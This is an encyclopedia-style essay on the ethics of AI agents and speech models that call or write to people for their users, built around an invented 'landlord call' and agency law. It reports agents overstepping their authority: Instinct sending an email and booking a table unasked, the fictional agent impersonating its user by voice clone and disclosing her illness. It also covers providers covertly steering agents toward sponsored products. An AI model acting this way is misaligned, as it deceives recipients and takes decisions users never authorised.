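# Ethics of multimodal models and AI agents that mediate human communication

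## From text chatbots to agents that see, speak and act for people

The ethics of AI-mediated communication concerns what people owe one another when software writes, speaks or negotiates for them. It draws on AI ethics, the study of persuasion, and the much older law and custom that govern people who act for others, such as brokers, secretaries and interpreters. Most ethical writing about chatbots developed around a simpler situation, in which one person types a question and a program types an answer. The concerns are whether the answer is true, whether it could help someone do harm, and whether the person comes to rely on it too much.

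As of late 2026, companies sell systems that can look at a photograph, hold a spoken conversation and telephone a stranger. Writers disagree about how much ethical rules must change to cover them. Some think the existing rules for tools and for human representatives are enough. Others would give an AI agent a duty of loyalty to its user, or start from the moral claims of the person it contacts, or bar it from certain conversations altogether.

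### How the systems work

A text chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Each time the user types a message, the software passes the whole conversation so far to the model, which produces a reply one fragment at a time. The reply appears on the screen, and nothing more happens until the user types again. If the chatbot drafts a rude letter, nobody else receives it unless the user sends it.

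A multimodal model takes in or produces speech, images or video as well as text. It converts every input into the same kind of numbers it uses for words. A photograph of a lease and a question about the lease then form one sequence, and the model can answer the question from the picture.

Engineers have built voice systems in two ways. In the older design, one program turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. This works, but the transcript keeps only the words. *Dessa*, the page on which Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, presents its own speech model, gives the example of a sentence that changes meaning depending on which word the speaker stresses. The transcript is the same each time. It also loses sarcasm, sighs and cracks in the voice. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without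 a transcript, so it can respond to how a person said something.

Some of these models are also full-duplex, which means they can listen and talk at the same time. The term comes from telephone engineering, where it describes a line that carries both voices at once, unlike a half-duplex walkie-talkie, on which only one person can talk at a time. The user can interrupt a full-duplex speech model and it will adjust, and the model can say "yeah" or "got it" while the user is still speaking.

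An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions for someone. It is an agent because it works in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which might include a web browser, a calendar, an email account and a phone line. The model outputs the next step, the software carries it out and feeds the result back, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops for input from its user. OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a version with its own computer that could, for example, plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI has since marked that announcement as out of date.

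An agent's ability to act in a series of steps matters more for ethics than its ability to hear and speak. A chatbot's output reaches other people only through its user, who can read it first, whereas an agent can message other people directly, and the user may see those messages only afterwards. On a live phone call, nobody can approve each sentence before the agent speaks it.

### What companies sell at the end of 2026

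The newest product is Google's Call for Me, released on September 24, 2026, which lets the Gemini assistant telephone businesses for users. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, gives the example of a customer who has ordered one pizza and now wants two. The customer tells the Gemini app, and Gemini calls the restaurant, works through the phone menu, waits on hold, and tells whoever answers that it is an AI assistant calling on someone's behalf. The user can read a live transcript and take over at any moment. Google first offered the feature to paying US subscribers who owned its Pixel 11 phone and had joined a test programme, then added the Pixel 10 in November.

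*Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google limits what Gemini can do when it calls businesses for users. The call comes from the user's own number, and Gemini discloses that the call is being recorded. Gemini will not carry out financial transactions or pass on sensitive health information, so the user has to step in for those. Google also bars emergency calls, political messages and unsolicited telemarketing. Businesses can opt out of the calls, although Chen found it unclear how the opt-out works in practice for all of them.

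Meta opened a similar service in mid-November. Its assistant, Muse, calls US restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other businesses for anyone who pays at least $20 a month, with a $100 tier for heavier use (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). It handles routine tasks such as scheduling appointments, making reservations and waiting on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). During the trial, businesses hung up on Muse, and Meta tried human callers for a while (TechSpot, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*).

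So far most of these calls go to business lines, where answering strangers is part of someone's job, but that is starting to change. Grok Bot, a rival assistant, already phones private individuals who have consented to its calls, as Keverenge notes in the same comparison. Anthropic's Claude can place calls through other companies' add-ons. Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations*, reported signs that Google may let Gemini call a user's friends and family to give them news, or to ask them a question and report the answer.

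Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI announced on September 29, 2026, work mostly in writing. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after its user has closed the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. When it has no assigned task, a dot reads through the connected apps and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), an essay on the blog of a company that sells its own assistant, cites an example from OpenAI's launch text. An early tester had forgotten to bill a publication. Without being asked, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he had approved it.

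On December 2, OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus at no extra cost. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored, and that Plus users in the US can try Wallet, a ChatGPT feature that completes purchases with the user's approval.

Block's speech model, Dessa, also shows where voice products are heading, though it is not for sale. Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder, announced it on October 23, and EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) found no date for a public release. Dessa is a full-duplex, speech-to-speech model that Block trained only on recordings of human conversation, with no text. In the published clips, it laughs mid-sentence and gasps at a surprise. Block chose those clips, so they show what the model can do at its best and are weak evidence of how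 reliably it reads a stranger's mood. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026) that Block wants invited researchers to focus on testing how such a voice might deceive people. OpenAI had released its own full-duplex model, GPT-Live, earlier in the year, according to the same report.

### AI-mediated communication and its dimensions

Researchers had a name for much of this before the products existed. In 2020, *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, applied the term to mediated exchanges between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one party by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to serve that party's communicative or interpersonal aims. Their term "computational agent" is much broader than "AI agent" in the sense above and includes spelling correctors.

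The phrases "between people" and "on behalf of" largely determine what the definition covers. Under the first, Hancock and colleagues exclude conversations with Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa because those assistants do not represent another individual. By the same test, chatting with a text chatbot is not AI-mediated communication, but pasting one of its paragraphs into an email to a friend is. Under the second, the definition includes a candidate for office who uses a bot to talk with thousands of voters, but not the software that ranks posts in a Facebook feed, which supports communication only indirectly. Hancock and colleagues thought a concept that included every such algorithm would be too broad to guide research.

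They then describe the systems along five dimensions. The examples below are mostly theirs.

| Dimension | What it describes | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much the AI changes the message | Correcting the spelling | Generating an entirely new message |
| Media type | The medium in which the AI works | Suggesting a text reply | Altering a person's appearance on video |
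| Optimization goal | What the AI tries to achieve with the message | Making a sentence clearer | Making the sender seem trustworthy or attractive |
| Autonomy | How far the AI works without the sender's supervision | Offering three replies for the sender to choose from | Holding a conversation with minimal input from the sender |
| Role orientation | Whose side of the exchange the AI serves | Helping the sender to reply faster | Helping the receiver to judge whether the sender is lying |

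Only magnitude and autonomy are scales. Media type, goal and role are categories, and "low" and "high" in those rows mean something closer to "familiar" and "contested". For example, Hancock and colleagues observe that people widely accept AI that improves clarity, such as autocorrect and machine translation, but that it is less certain how they will respond to AI that improves the impression a sender makes.

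Magnitude and autonomy are easy to confuse, but in practice one can be high while the other is low. When a user taps a ready-made reply in Gmail, the machine has written every word, but the user has decided to send it. An agent that forwards its user's own form letter to forty landlords leaves the text unchanged but chooses the recipients itself. Someone who objects to the ready-made reply probably minds that the words are not the sender's, while someone who objects to the forty letters more likely minds that nobody was supervising the agent.

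Hancock and colleagues also call synchronicity a key dimension, though they leave it out of their list of five. A user can reread an email before sending it, but supervising a phone call requires following along and being ready to interrupt.

Guerrero-Solé (2022), in *IMAGINE*, finds a larger gap. He objects that the definition covers only the making of messages and leaves out AI that measures how the receiver reacts and uses the reaction to shape what comes next. In his own model, one system creates the content, another monitors the person exposed to it, and a third adjusts the content to suit the goal. As stated, his objection is somewhat too strong. Hancock and colleagues allow a computational agent to analyse any source of data, which would include a receiver's tone of voice, and their receiver-side examples include tools that detect emotion. But those tools serve the receiver. None of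 the five dimensions covers how closely a system working for the sender watches the receiver, and this has become a practical matter with speech models that respond to tone. In 2022 Guerrero-Solé was thinking of brain scans and facial expressions, but a phone line may be enough for this kind of monitoring.

### Four parties

Hancock and colleagues describe autonomy using the principal-agent relation from economics. In their account, the human communicator is the principal and delegates some authority to the AI. The principal is the person the agent acts for, usually its user. Delegation means giving the agent a task and the authority to carry it out. An agent that contacts other people involves three more roles. The recipient is the person it addresses, who often did not choose to deal with an AI. The subject is anyone the shared information is about. The provider is the company that builds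 or runs the agent.

When a person uses a text chatbot alone, usually only the user and the provider are involved. Users often type things about other people, such as a sister or a boss, who then become subjects of the conversation. But there is still no recipient, and the chatbot's output about those people stays between the user and the provider.

In the case of the forgotten invoice, the tester is the principal, the publication is the recipient, and anyone the invoice names is a subject. OpenAI is the provider, and it wrote the rule that made the dot wait for approval. Reynar quotes OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you", and it may feel that way to the tester. For the publication's accounts department the description is a poor one, because an extension of the tester would not run on another company's computers under that company's rules.

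An agent with access to someone's accounts can quickly end up handling information about many other people. AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) mentions organizing inboxes full of emails and texts as one of the everyday jobs for agents. Many of those texts were written by friends who did not expect software to read them, let alone draw on them in a conversation with a third person.

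Google, not the customer or the restaurant, decided that Gemini should introduce itself as an AI and avoid health matters. The provider's role is easy to overlook because it is silent during the call. Providers also have their own interests, since they sell subscriptions and want the calls to succeed.

### The landlord call

An invented case brings these elements together. It is deliberately small.

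> *The landlord call*
>
> Ana cannot pay this month's rent on time, so she tells her AI agent to phone her landlord and ask for two more weeks. The agent calls using a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like Ana. Nobody has told the landlord that an AI is speaking, and he thinks he is talking to Ana. He hesitates at the request. The agent detects this and mentions that Ana has been ill. This is true, but the agent knows it from her email, and Ana never said whether it could mention her illness.

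The case leaves out the landlord's answer, so that nobody judges the call by whether it worked.

No product described above would make exactly this call. Gemini would have introduced itself as an AI, and Google's limits would have kept it from mentioning the illness. Gemini or Muse might not ring the landlord at all, because it is unclear whether a man who lets out one flat counts as a business. But the necessary capabilities exist separately. Agents make phone calls and read their users' email, and speech models respond to tone. Voice cloning is the oldest of these capabilities, and Hancock and colleagues cite software from 2017 that synthesised new speech for a given speaker.

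Of the five dimensions, the call ranks near the high end on magnitude and autonomy, since the agent produces every word and Ana supervises none of them. The medium is sound, the goal is the landlord's consent, and the agent serves the sender. The dimensions don't capture the moment that most people would probably want to discuss, when the agent detects the landlord's hesitation and changes its approach. Ana is both principal and subject, because the illness is hers. The landlord is the recipient, and if the provider keeps a recording that includes his pause, he becomes a subject as well.

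There is an older comparison in the background. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that booked an appointment by phone in a lifelike voice full of "um" and "mm-hmm" and did not reveal that it was a machine. Critics attacked Google for deceiving the person who answered. Duplex, however, did not borrow the voice of anyone that person knew, and it had an appointment to make, with no private fact to disclose. The landlord call raises the old complaint and several others:

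- Ana told the agent to ask for two weeks. Did that give it permission to use her illness as a reason?
- If Ana had agreed to everything beforehand, the voice included, would that settle the matter, or does the landlord have some say in whom he is talking to?
- Would it have been enough for the agent to state at the start that it was an AI, and then carry on in Ana's voice?
- The agent brought up the illness because the landlord hesitated. Ana might well have done the same. Is it manipulation in the one case and ordinary pleading in the other?
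- The landlord now believes that he has spoken to Ana. Who answers for that false belief: Ana, the provider, or both?
- What may the provider do with a recording that holds his voice and her medical news?
- Should Ana have made this call herself, even if the agent would have made it better?
- The next time Ana really does phone, how will he know?

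## The view that existing rules for tools and human representatives are enough

Those who hold this view think that an AI agent speaking on the telephone is much like a human representative, and that most questions about it already have answers. People have long spoken through others. A secretary declines an invitation, a broker negotiates the price of a house, an interpreter translates a patient's complaint for the doctor, and a ghostwriter produces a memoir that its named author may barely have read. Few people think any of this is dishonest in itself, and law and custom settled long ago who is responsible for what. If a broker buys at the price the client named, the client has to pay, and if an interpreter gets a word wrong, the doctor does not blame the patient.

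Some people who hold this view treat the agent as a tool, so its actions count as the user's own. Others treat it as something like a human representative and apply the rules for representatives. For most purposes, both approaches make a person responsible for the call, but they lead to different conclusions about Ana's illness.

In the United States, current law better supports treating AI agents as tools than as human representatives. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, includes a comment describing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the comment and points out that the words "at present" qualify it, which leaves room for a different rule later.

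The Belgian legal scholar Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble ordinary products, and that the law of negligence and defective products can deal with the harm they do, after some adjustment. He criticizes what he calls "technological exceptionalism", the habit among scholars of claiming that each new technology is unique and needs its own legal regime, while overlooking old rules that have survived larger changes. Writing in December 2025, he allowed that rapid progress might call for deeper reform.

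Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draw only partly on the rules for human representatives. They think it is a mistake to equate software with a human representative, but they use agency law, the body of rules about one person acting for another, to list things that can go wrong. They then look for engineering that prevents them. For example, a human buyer can ignore an instruction to report back, but a program that shops through a store's API, the interface by which one program makes requests of another, can do only what the API allows. No purchase goes through unless the store cooperates. The argument is good for shopping but much weaker for phone calls, because a landlord has no API. A speech model can say anything to him that a person could, and he can only stop it by hanging up.

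### Authority and liability in the landlord call

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists only if the principal agrees to have someone act for her and under her control, and that person agrees to do it. Software cannot consent in this sense, so Desai and Riedl, like Kolt, use the rules as a comparison without claiming that they apply directly. The comparison is easiest to follow if we imagine that Ana has sent a secretary.

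Actual authority is the permission the principal has really given. A representative has it if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to act that way. Some of this authority is express, meaning the principal put it into words, and the rest is implied, because nobody can spell out every step. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant in the afternoon to get a document to a distant office by nine the next morning and says it is urgent. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive service, since the employer stressed speed and never mentioned price.

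Ana expressly authorised the request for two weeks. It is harder to say whether she authorised the agent to mention her illness. A tenant who asks for time should expect the landlord to ask why, so authority to make the request includes authority to give some explanation. But a secretary who had read about the illness in Ana's inbox would probably have said that it had been a difficult month, or would have phoned Ana first. The disclosure also can't be undone, unlike the loss of $75 on an overpriced courier, which someone can repay. The agent therefore most likely exceeded its authority, though only slightly. The answer might change if Ana had once told the same landlord that a payment was late because she was ill.

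None of this depends on whether an AI agent has beliefs. Desai and Riedl's test is what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation with the same knowledge, and a court can apply it to a machine's conduct.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with a representative. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching text, explains that actual authority depends on the representative's reasonable belief that she may act for the principal, while apparent authority depends on the third party's reasonable belief that she may. In both cases, the belief must come from something the principal said or did. For example, a firm might give someone the title of purchasing manager but privately forbid her to spend more than $1,000. A supplier who has never heard of the limit can hold the firm to an order for $5,000.

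*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the doctrine of apparent authority already covers customer-service bots, so a company that replaces staff with software bears the risk of what the software promises. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, predicts that customers will make this argument. Desai and Riedl note that Air Canada lost a case in 2024 after its chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer. However, the Canadian tribunal decided the case on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, so it supports holding companies liable for what their bots promise but does not show that apparent authority is the right basis for that liability.

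The landlord does not fit the pattern because he does not know that there is a representative, so he has no belief about a representative's authority. Agency law has rules for the undisclosed principal, where a buyer turns out to have been acting for someone else. The seller can then hold the representative to the contract, since the representative is the only person he knew about. The landlord, however, knows about Ana and not about the agent. The nearest rule is estoppel, under which a person who intentionally or carelessly lets someone believe that a deal is on her behalf can be liable if the other person acts on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. If the agent had also promised a $50 late fee, and the landlord had granted the two weeks because of it, Ana could hardly refuse to pay on the ground that a machine had made the promise, especially since it spoke in her voice.

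A principal can approve an act after the fact by ratifying it, which DeMott's *Ratification* defines as assenting to be bound by something her representative did without authority. Suppose Ana hears about the call that evening and keeps the two weeks. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the events. If the app told her only that the landlord had agreed, she has not ratified the mention of her illness. If she read the transcript and did not object, she arguably has, though ratification doesn't change the fact that the landlord knows about her illness.

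Strictly speaking, a program may be unable to do anything that a principal could ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about an unlawful advertising text message in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of a firm that was not their agent. This problem does not arise if the program is treated as a tool, because the call was then Ana's from the start and she has nothing to ratify.

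The remaining issue is liability for torts, or civil wrongs. Employers are liable for those their employees commit in the course of their work. Kolt notes that a principal is also liable for harm that results from her own negligence in choosing or supervising a representative. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to avoid liability typically argue that the relationship never existed or that the representative exceeded his authority. Both excuses are tempting when the representative is an AI agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if less control meant less liability, people could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Anyone who thinks the existing rules are enough therefore has to say that Ana is responsible for the act of sending the agent out.

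### A right to delegate

If people may act through representatives, perhaps others should not be free to turn those representatives away. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an AI agent that acts with their authority. Their main reason, drawn from the theory of delegation, is that a delegate only exercises an entitlement the principal already has. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, since refusing to deal with the surrogate would shut out the patient. They also compare it to a web browser, which a site should not get to choose for its visitors.

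A platform might reply that it can already forbid users from lending their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend may get something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a paying customer. That is true of the agent, but the company behind it may well have a use for what the agent reads. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent that gathers training data for its provider has exceeded its authority and acted wrongly. This principle is sound but hard for a user to enforce. The medical comparison is also weaker than it seems, because a surrogate acts for a patient who cannot speak, while Ana could have picked up the phone.

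Pattison and colleagues only partly support relying on existing rules. They draw on agency law for the right to delegate, but they want new rules to secure it. They argue that current American law on automated access developed around programs that copy websites in bulk, and that it lets platforms block a user's agent as well as those programs. Under their proposals, platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms and by the least restrictive means. Agents would have to identify themselves and the people who authorised them.

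The delegation principle would support Ana if applied to phone calls. She is free to ask her landlord for more time, so she is also free to have an agent ask for her. But the duty of identification would count against her, because the agent pretended to be her.

### What caution would cost

Holders of this view also consider what people would lose if suspicion of AI kept agents from making phone calls. Pattison and colleagues point out that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants are now available mainly to the wealthy, and that agents could give other people something similar. People who cannot easily use a telephone have the clearest need. Relay services, in which an operator reads aloud what a deaf caller types, are a long-accepted precedent.

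Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether a call from Meta's Muse might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that British equality law requires services to make so that disabled people can use them. He asks with some dread, because he can imagine people using their agents to abuse the law. The question is a good one, but it comes from a blog post, with no ruling or study behind it. The argument for speakers of other languages is as old as interpreting, and it also rests more on common sense than on measurement.

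Some evidence comes from clinics. Gong, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *In the Middle, Not on Top*, studied CLEAR, a messaging system for places where a clinician may see 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each. After a visit, CLEAR rewrites the instructions in simpler words, helps the patient draft questions, and gives the clinician a summary of what is still unclear. Gong and colleagues first explored the problem with 6 providers and 20 patients, then ran a user study with 8 providers and 20 patients.

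The real patients in the study said they felt more confident about understanding their care and found it easier to put a "too basic" question to a machine. Providers said they had less work preparing replies. But Gong and colleagues report no comparison group and no test of whether patients understood more, so the findings show only what a few dozen people thought of the tool. They also warn that a summary can make a provisional judgement look settled, and that a sensitive remark can reach clinicians the patient never meant to tell. CLEAR represents neither the patient nor the provider, so it is a good model for an interpreter but not for an agent that phones someone on a user's behalf.

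*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, again with real people. In 80 online sessions, 711 US residents discussed contested topics in small groups over four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. In some sessions, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o suggested messages that argued for the participant's own position. In others, its suggestions also drew on the views of the rest of the group and were meant to help find common ground.

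Huq and colleagues measured segregation as a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the opinions of people who shared a group. Segregation fell by 0.135 on average with the common-ground suggestions, a significant drop compared with sessions without AI. It did not change significantly with the one-sided suggestions, but the distance in opinion between groups grew faster than without AI. In a supplementary experiment, telling people to cooperate, without drafting anything for them, had no detectable effect on segregation.

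AI help with wording can keep people talking who would otherwise have drifted apart, at least for twelve minutes among anonymous strangers. The benefit came from the instruction, since the same model did not produce it when given a different one. The one-sided instruction was unusually harsh, telling the model to reinforce the participant's stance "even if it is divisive". But Ana's agent is still more like that version, because its task is to get her what she asked for.

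The most ambitious promise of these agents is to widen deliberation by debating public questions for people who don't have time to. Low, Duys and colleagues opened a public website to try this, which they describe in *HABERMOLT* (2026). An agent interviews its user, stores the answers, and then joins debates without the user present. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and a voting rule determines the winner.

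Habermolt has real users, but software does much of what happens in their name. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues also found that the site's method produced more representative statements than nine alternatives, but two AI models judged this on ten debates, without input from users.

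Users can correct anything their agent has written, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Perhaps most of the others were content, but a person who never looks at what an agent has said for her has not ratified it, because ratification requires knowledge.

### Where the comparison strains

A secretary can refuse to pretend to be Ana. If she behaves disgracefully on the phone, Ana can dismiss her, the landlord can sue her, and other people will hear about it. Kolt finds such controls largely unreliable for AI agents. Commissions and the threat of prison do not, by default, motivate an agent, and designing it to seek money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Close supervision is difficult when an agent works faster than anyone can read, and it defeats the purpose of having one. He adds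 that the problem with human representatives is motivation, but AI agents often lack competence, which rewards cannot fix.

AI agents can refuse some requests. Google's limits on Gemini would have stopped parts of the landlord call, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors for agents that refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit their principals. But Google sets Gemini's limits in advance for every customer, whereas a secretary decides whether to refuse by using her own judgement of the case in front of her.

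A bad secretary wrongs only the people she deals with, whereas an AI agent can make thousands of decisions in seconds, as the law firm Thomson Geer notes. Unlike most secretaries, an AI agent may also belong to another company. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that secretly instructs a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls such companies shadow principals. She argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, but she would adapt it rather than abandon it. Others conclude that the agent should owe its user a duty of loyalty.

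Defenders of the existing rules reply that courts don't need to punish software because they can make the person who sent the agent or the company that built it pay, and companies do care about money and reputation. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* would place liability on whoever deploys the machine. Herbosch argues that the developer is generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because it chooses the training data and the safeguards, but would hold users liable when they understood the risk and went ahead. Kolt would similarly consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

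Scale may even strengthen this reply. Herbosch mentions the Learned Hand test, under which omitting a precaution is negligent only if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm (B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss). If the expected harm of one call is, say, one cent, a secretary is not negligent for failing to spend a dollar to avoid it. Over a million calls, the expected harm is $10,000, and a provider that could have prevented it with $5,000 of programming has been negligent. A full account would also have to include the calls that fail because people hang up on machines, as businesses did on Muse.

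L is the harder problem. Courts compensate people more readily for losing money than for being fooled, and the landlord may have suffered no loss that a court would recognize. Even when the loss is real, Herbosch concedes that victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. Liability therefore works better for the botched purchase than for the small deception.

### The verdict on the landlord call

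On this view, Ana did nothing wrong by having an AI agent ask for two more weeks to pay. Tenants have always been able to send a brother or an advice worker to ask for them. If the landlord agreed, his agreement is with Ana, and she must pay on the new date.

The rules for tools and the rules for human representatives treat the disclosure of Ana's illness differently. If the agent is a tool, Ana has told her landlord that she was ill, and she may regret it as people regret emails they sent too fast. If it is more like a secretary, it probably exceeded its authority, and the fault lies with whoever failed to set a limit. That may be Ana, who gave it full access to her inbox, or the provider, if it offered her no way to restrict what the agent could repeat. The landlord has little to complain about, since he heard a true reason for a late payment. It also matters little that the agent waited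 until he hesitated, because any competent broker listens for hesitation.

Using Ana's voice is different, because custom allows a secretary to speak for her employer but not to impersonate her. Ghostwriting is consistent with this custom, since readers know that public figures have help with their books, and a ghostwriter does not take live questions as the author. The call was therefore wrong under the existing rules, and no new principle about AI is needed to explain why. Ana is responsible for the landlord's false belief if she chose the voice, and the provider shares the blame if it made the clone the default. If the agent had said at the start that it was an AI calling for Ana, only the illness would still be open to dispute. It could even have used her voice, as long as the landlord knew that the voice was Ana's and that an AI was using it.

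## The view that an agent owes loyalty to the person it acts for

People who hold this view think that the change from giving advice to acting for the user matters more than whether the system uses text or speech. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but has to deal with the consequences of whatever an agent has promised or revealed to somebody else. They conclude that the agent should serve the user's interests as a good lawyer serves a client's, and that the company behind it should have a duty to make sure it does.

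Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, describes two cases involving an assistant called Instinct. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said it sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it only to find open dinner reservations. A chatbot would have given him a list, but Instinct booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

An agent can do a lot of work unsupervised without raising this problem. One of the 33 philosophy papers on AI agents reviewed in *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical autonomy from decisional autonomy. An agent that compares flats for an hour and then shows its user a shortlist is technically autonomous, but the user still decides. If the agent goes on to choose a flat and sign the lease itself, it has decisional autonomy too.

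### Balancing the user, the developer and society

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is the most detailed account of whose interests an agent should serve. Most of them worked at Google, which now sells such agents. They reject the idea that a good assistant simply does what its user wants, and name four parties whose goals can conflict: the assistant, the user, the developer and society.

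They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. It might pursue its own goals at the expense of the user or society, for example by manipulating the user. It might serve the developer at the expense of either, serve the user at society's expense, or restrict the user too much for a collective goal. They add two failures that benefit nobody, in which the assistant harms the user or society, for example when it breaks.

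Gabriel and colleagues do not include on their list an assistant that favours the user at the developer's expense. Strong privacy protections may deprive the developer of valuable data and so make the product fail commercially, but they do not think this has to count against the product ethically. Their scheme has no separate category for the landlord, who counts as part of society.

The word "disproportionately" matters because Gabriel and colleagues accept that an assistant may be partial to its user. Ana's agent therefore does not have to weigh her need for time against the landlord's need for money impartially. They also think that people have rights, including privacy, that an assistant should respect even when ignoring them would do more good overall. In their view, how much partiality is acceptable should depend on principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. This is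 a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it is little help to a company that has to settle now what its agent may say on the phone.

They develop this position partly by criticizing the well-known standard that chatbots should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think it has worked well so far but does not settle what to do when helping one person harms another. Chatbots face that conflict occasionally, while an agent that negotiates with strangers faces it in most of its work.

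*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant fails to register that only the in-house team should see it, which leads to a privacy breach. A human colleague would probably have known whom the lawyer meant. An assistant that asked about every such detail would avoid the mistake but be much less convenient.

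On this view, an agent owes its user more than correctly executed instructions, because it also influences what information and opportunities she encounters. It should therefore benefit her, respect her autonomy, attend to her needs over time, and fit into a flourishing life without replacing the people in it. By this standard, an agent that pleased a user by making every awkward call for her might still serve her badly.

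### From good behaviour to a duty

Human representatives already have a legal duty "to act loyally for the principal's benefit", a phrase Kolt quotes. Lawyers call someone with this duty a fiduciary, meaning a person who has power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's good. Kolt notes that AI agents can fall short of this duty even without self-interest, for example by using confidential information for marketing or for training new models that the user never requested.

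In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would put the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They doubt that American courts will find such a duty in existing agency law, since users do not directly control these companies as a principal controls a representative. Congress would therefore have to create the duty, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance.

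The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, bases the duty on what the company has led the user to expect. If the company designs an assistant to seem attentive to her interests, and she comes to rely on it, the company has in effect undertaken to act for her, even if its terms of service deny this. It then owes her loyalty, which means not putting its own interests before hers, and care, which includes finding out about harms she cannot detect. It also owes her good faith when it changes the product, and candour about anything she needs to know to protect herself. Lange limits the argument to assistants that people use over a long period. A general-purpose assistant that has gathered months of personal information qualifies, so an agent that reads Ana's email probably would too.

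Lange's most demanding claim is that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. The beneficiary cannot check the trustee's judgement and is entitled to judgement free of her own financial interest. If he is right, critics of a provider need only show that it profits from steering people and controls the features that would do so, without proving that its agent steered anyone.

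### What loyalty requires in practice

An agent most clearly breaches this duty when it secretly serves an advertiser or its own provider, as when a shopping agent favours its developer's partners. A company can arrange this through the system prompt, the instructions it adds to what the user types. The user still gets a product, but she loses part of the benefit of having an agent, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) counts as a harm.

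Current models are easy to influence in this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that most of 23 leading models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. It then repeats their experiments on twelve models and finds that a request of about twenty words from the user removed the effect on every one. Such a request does not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The result is encouraging for shoppers who know what to ask, but it is less useful to someone whose agent is on the phone, because she has no list of options in front of her.

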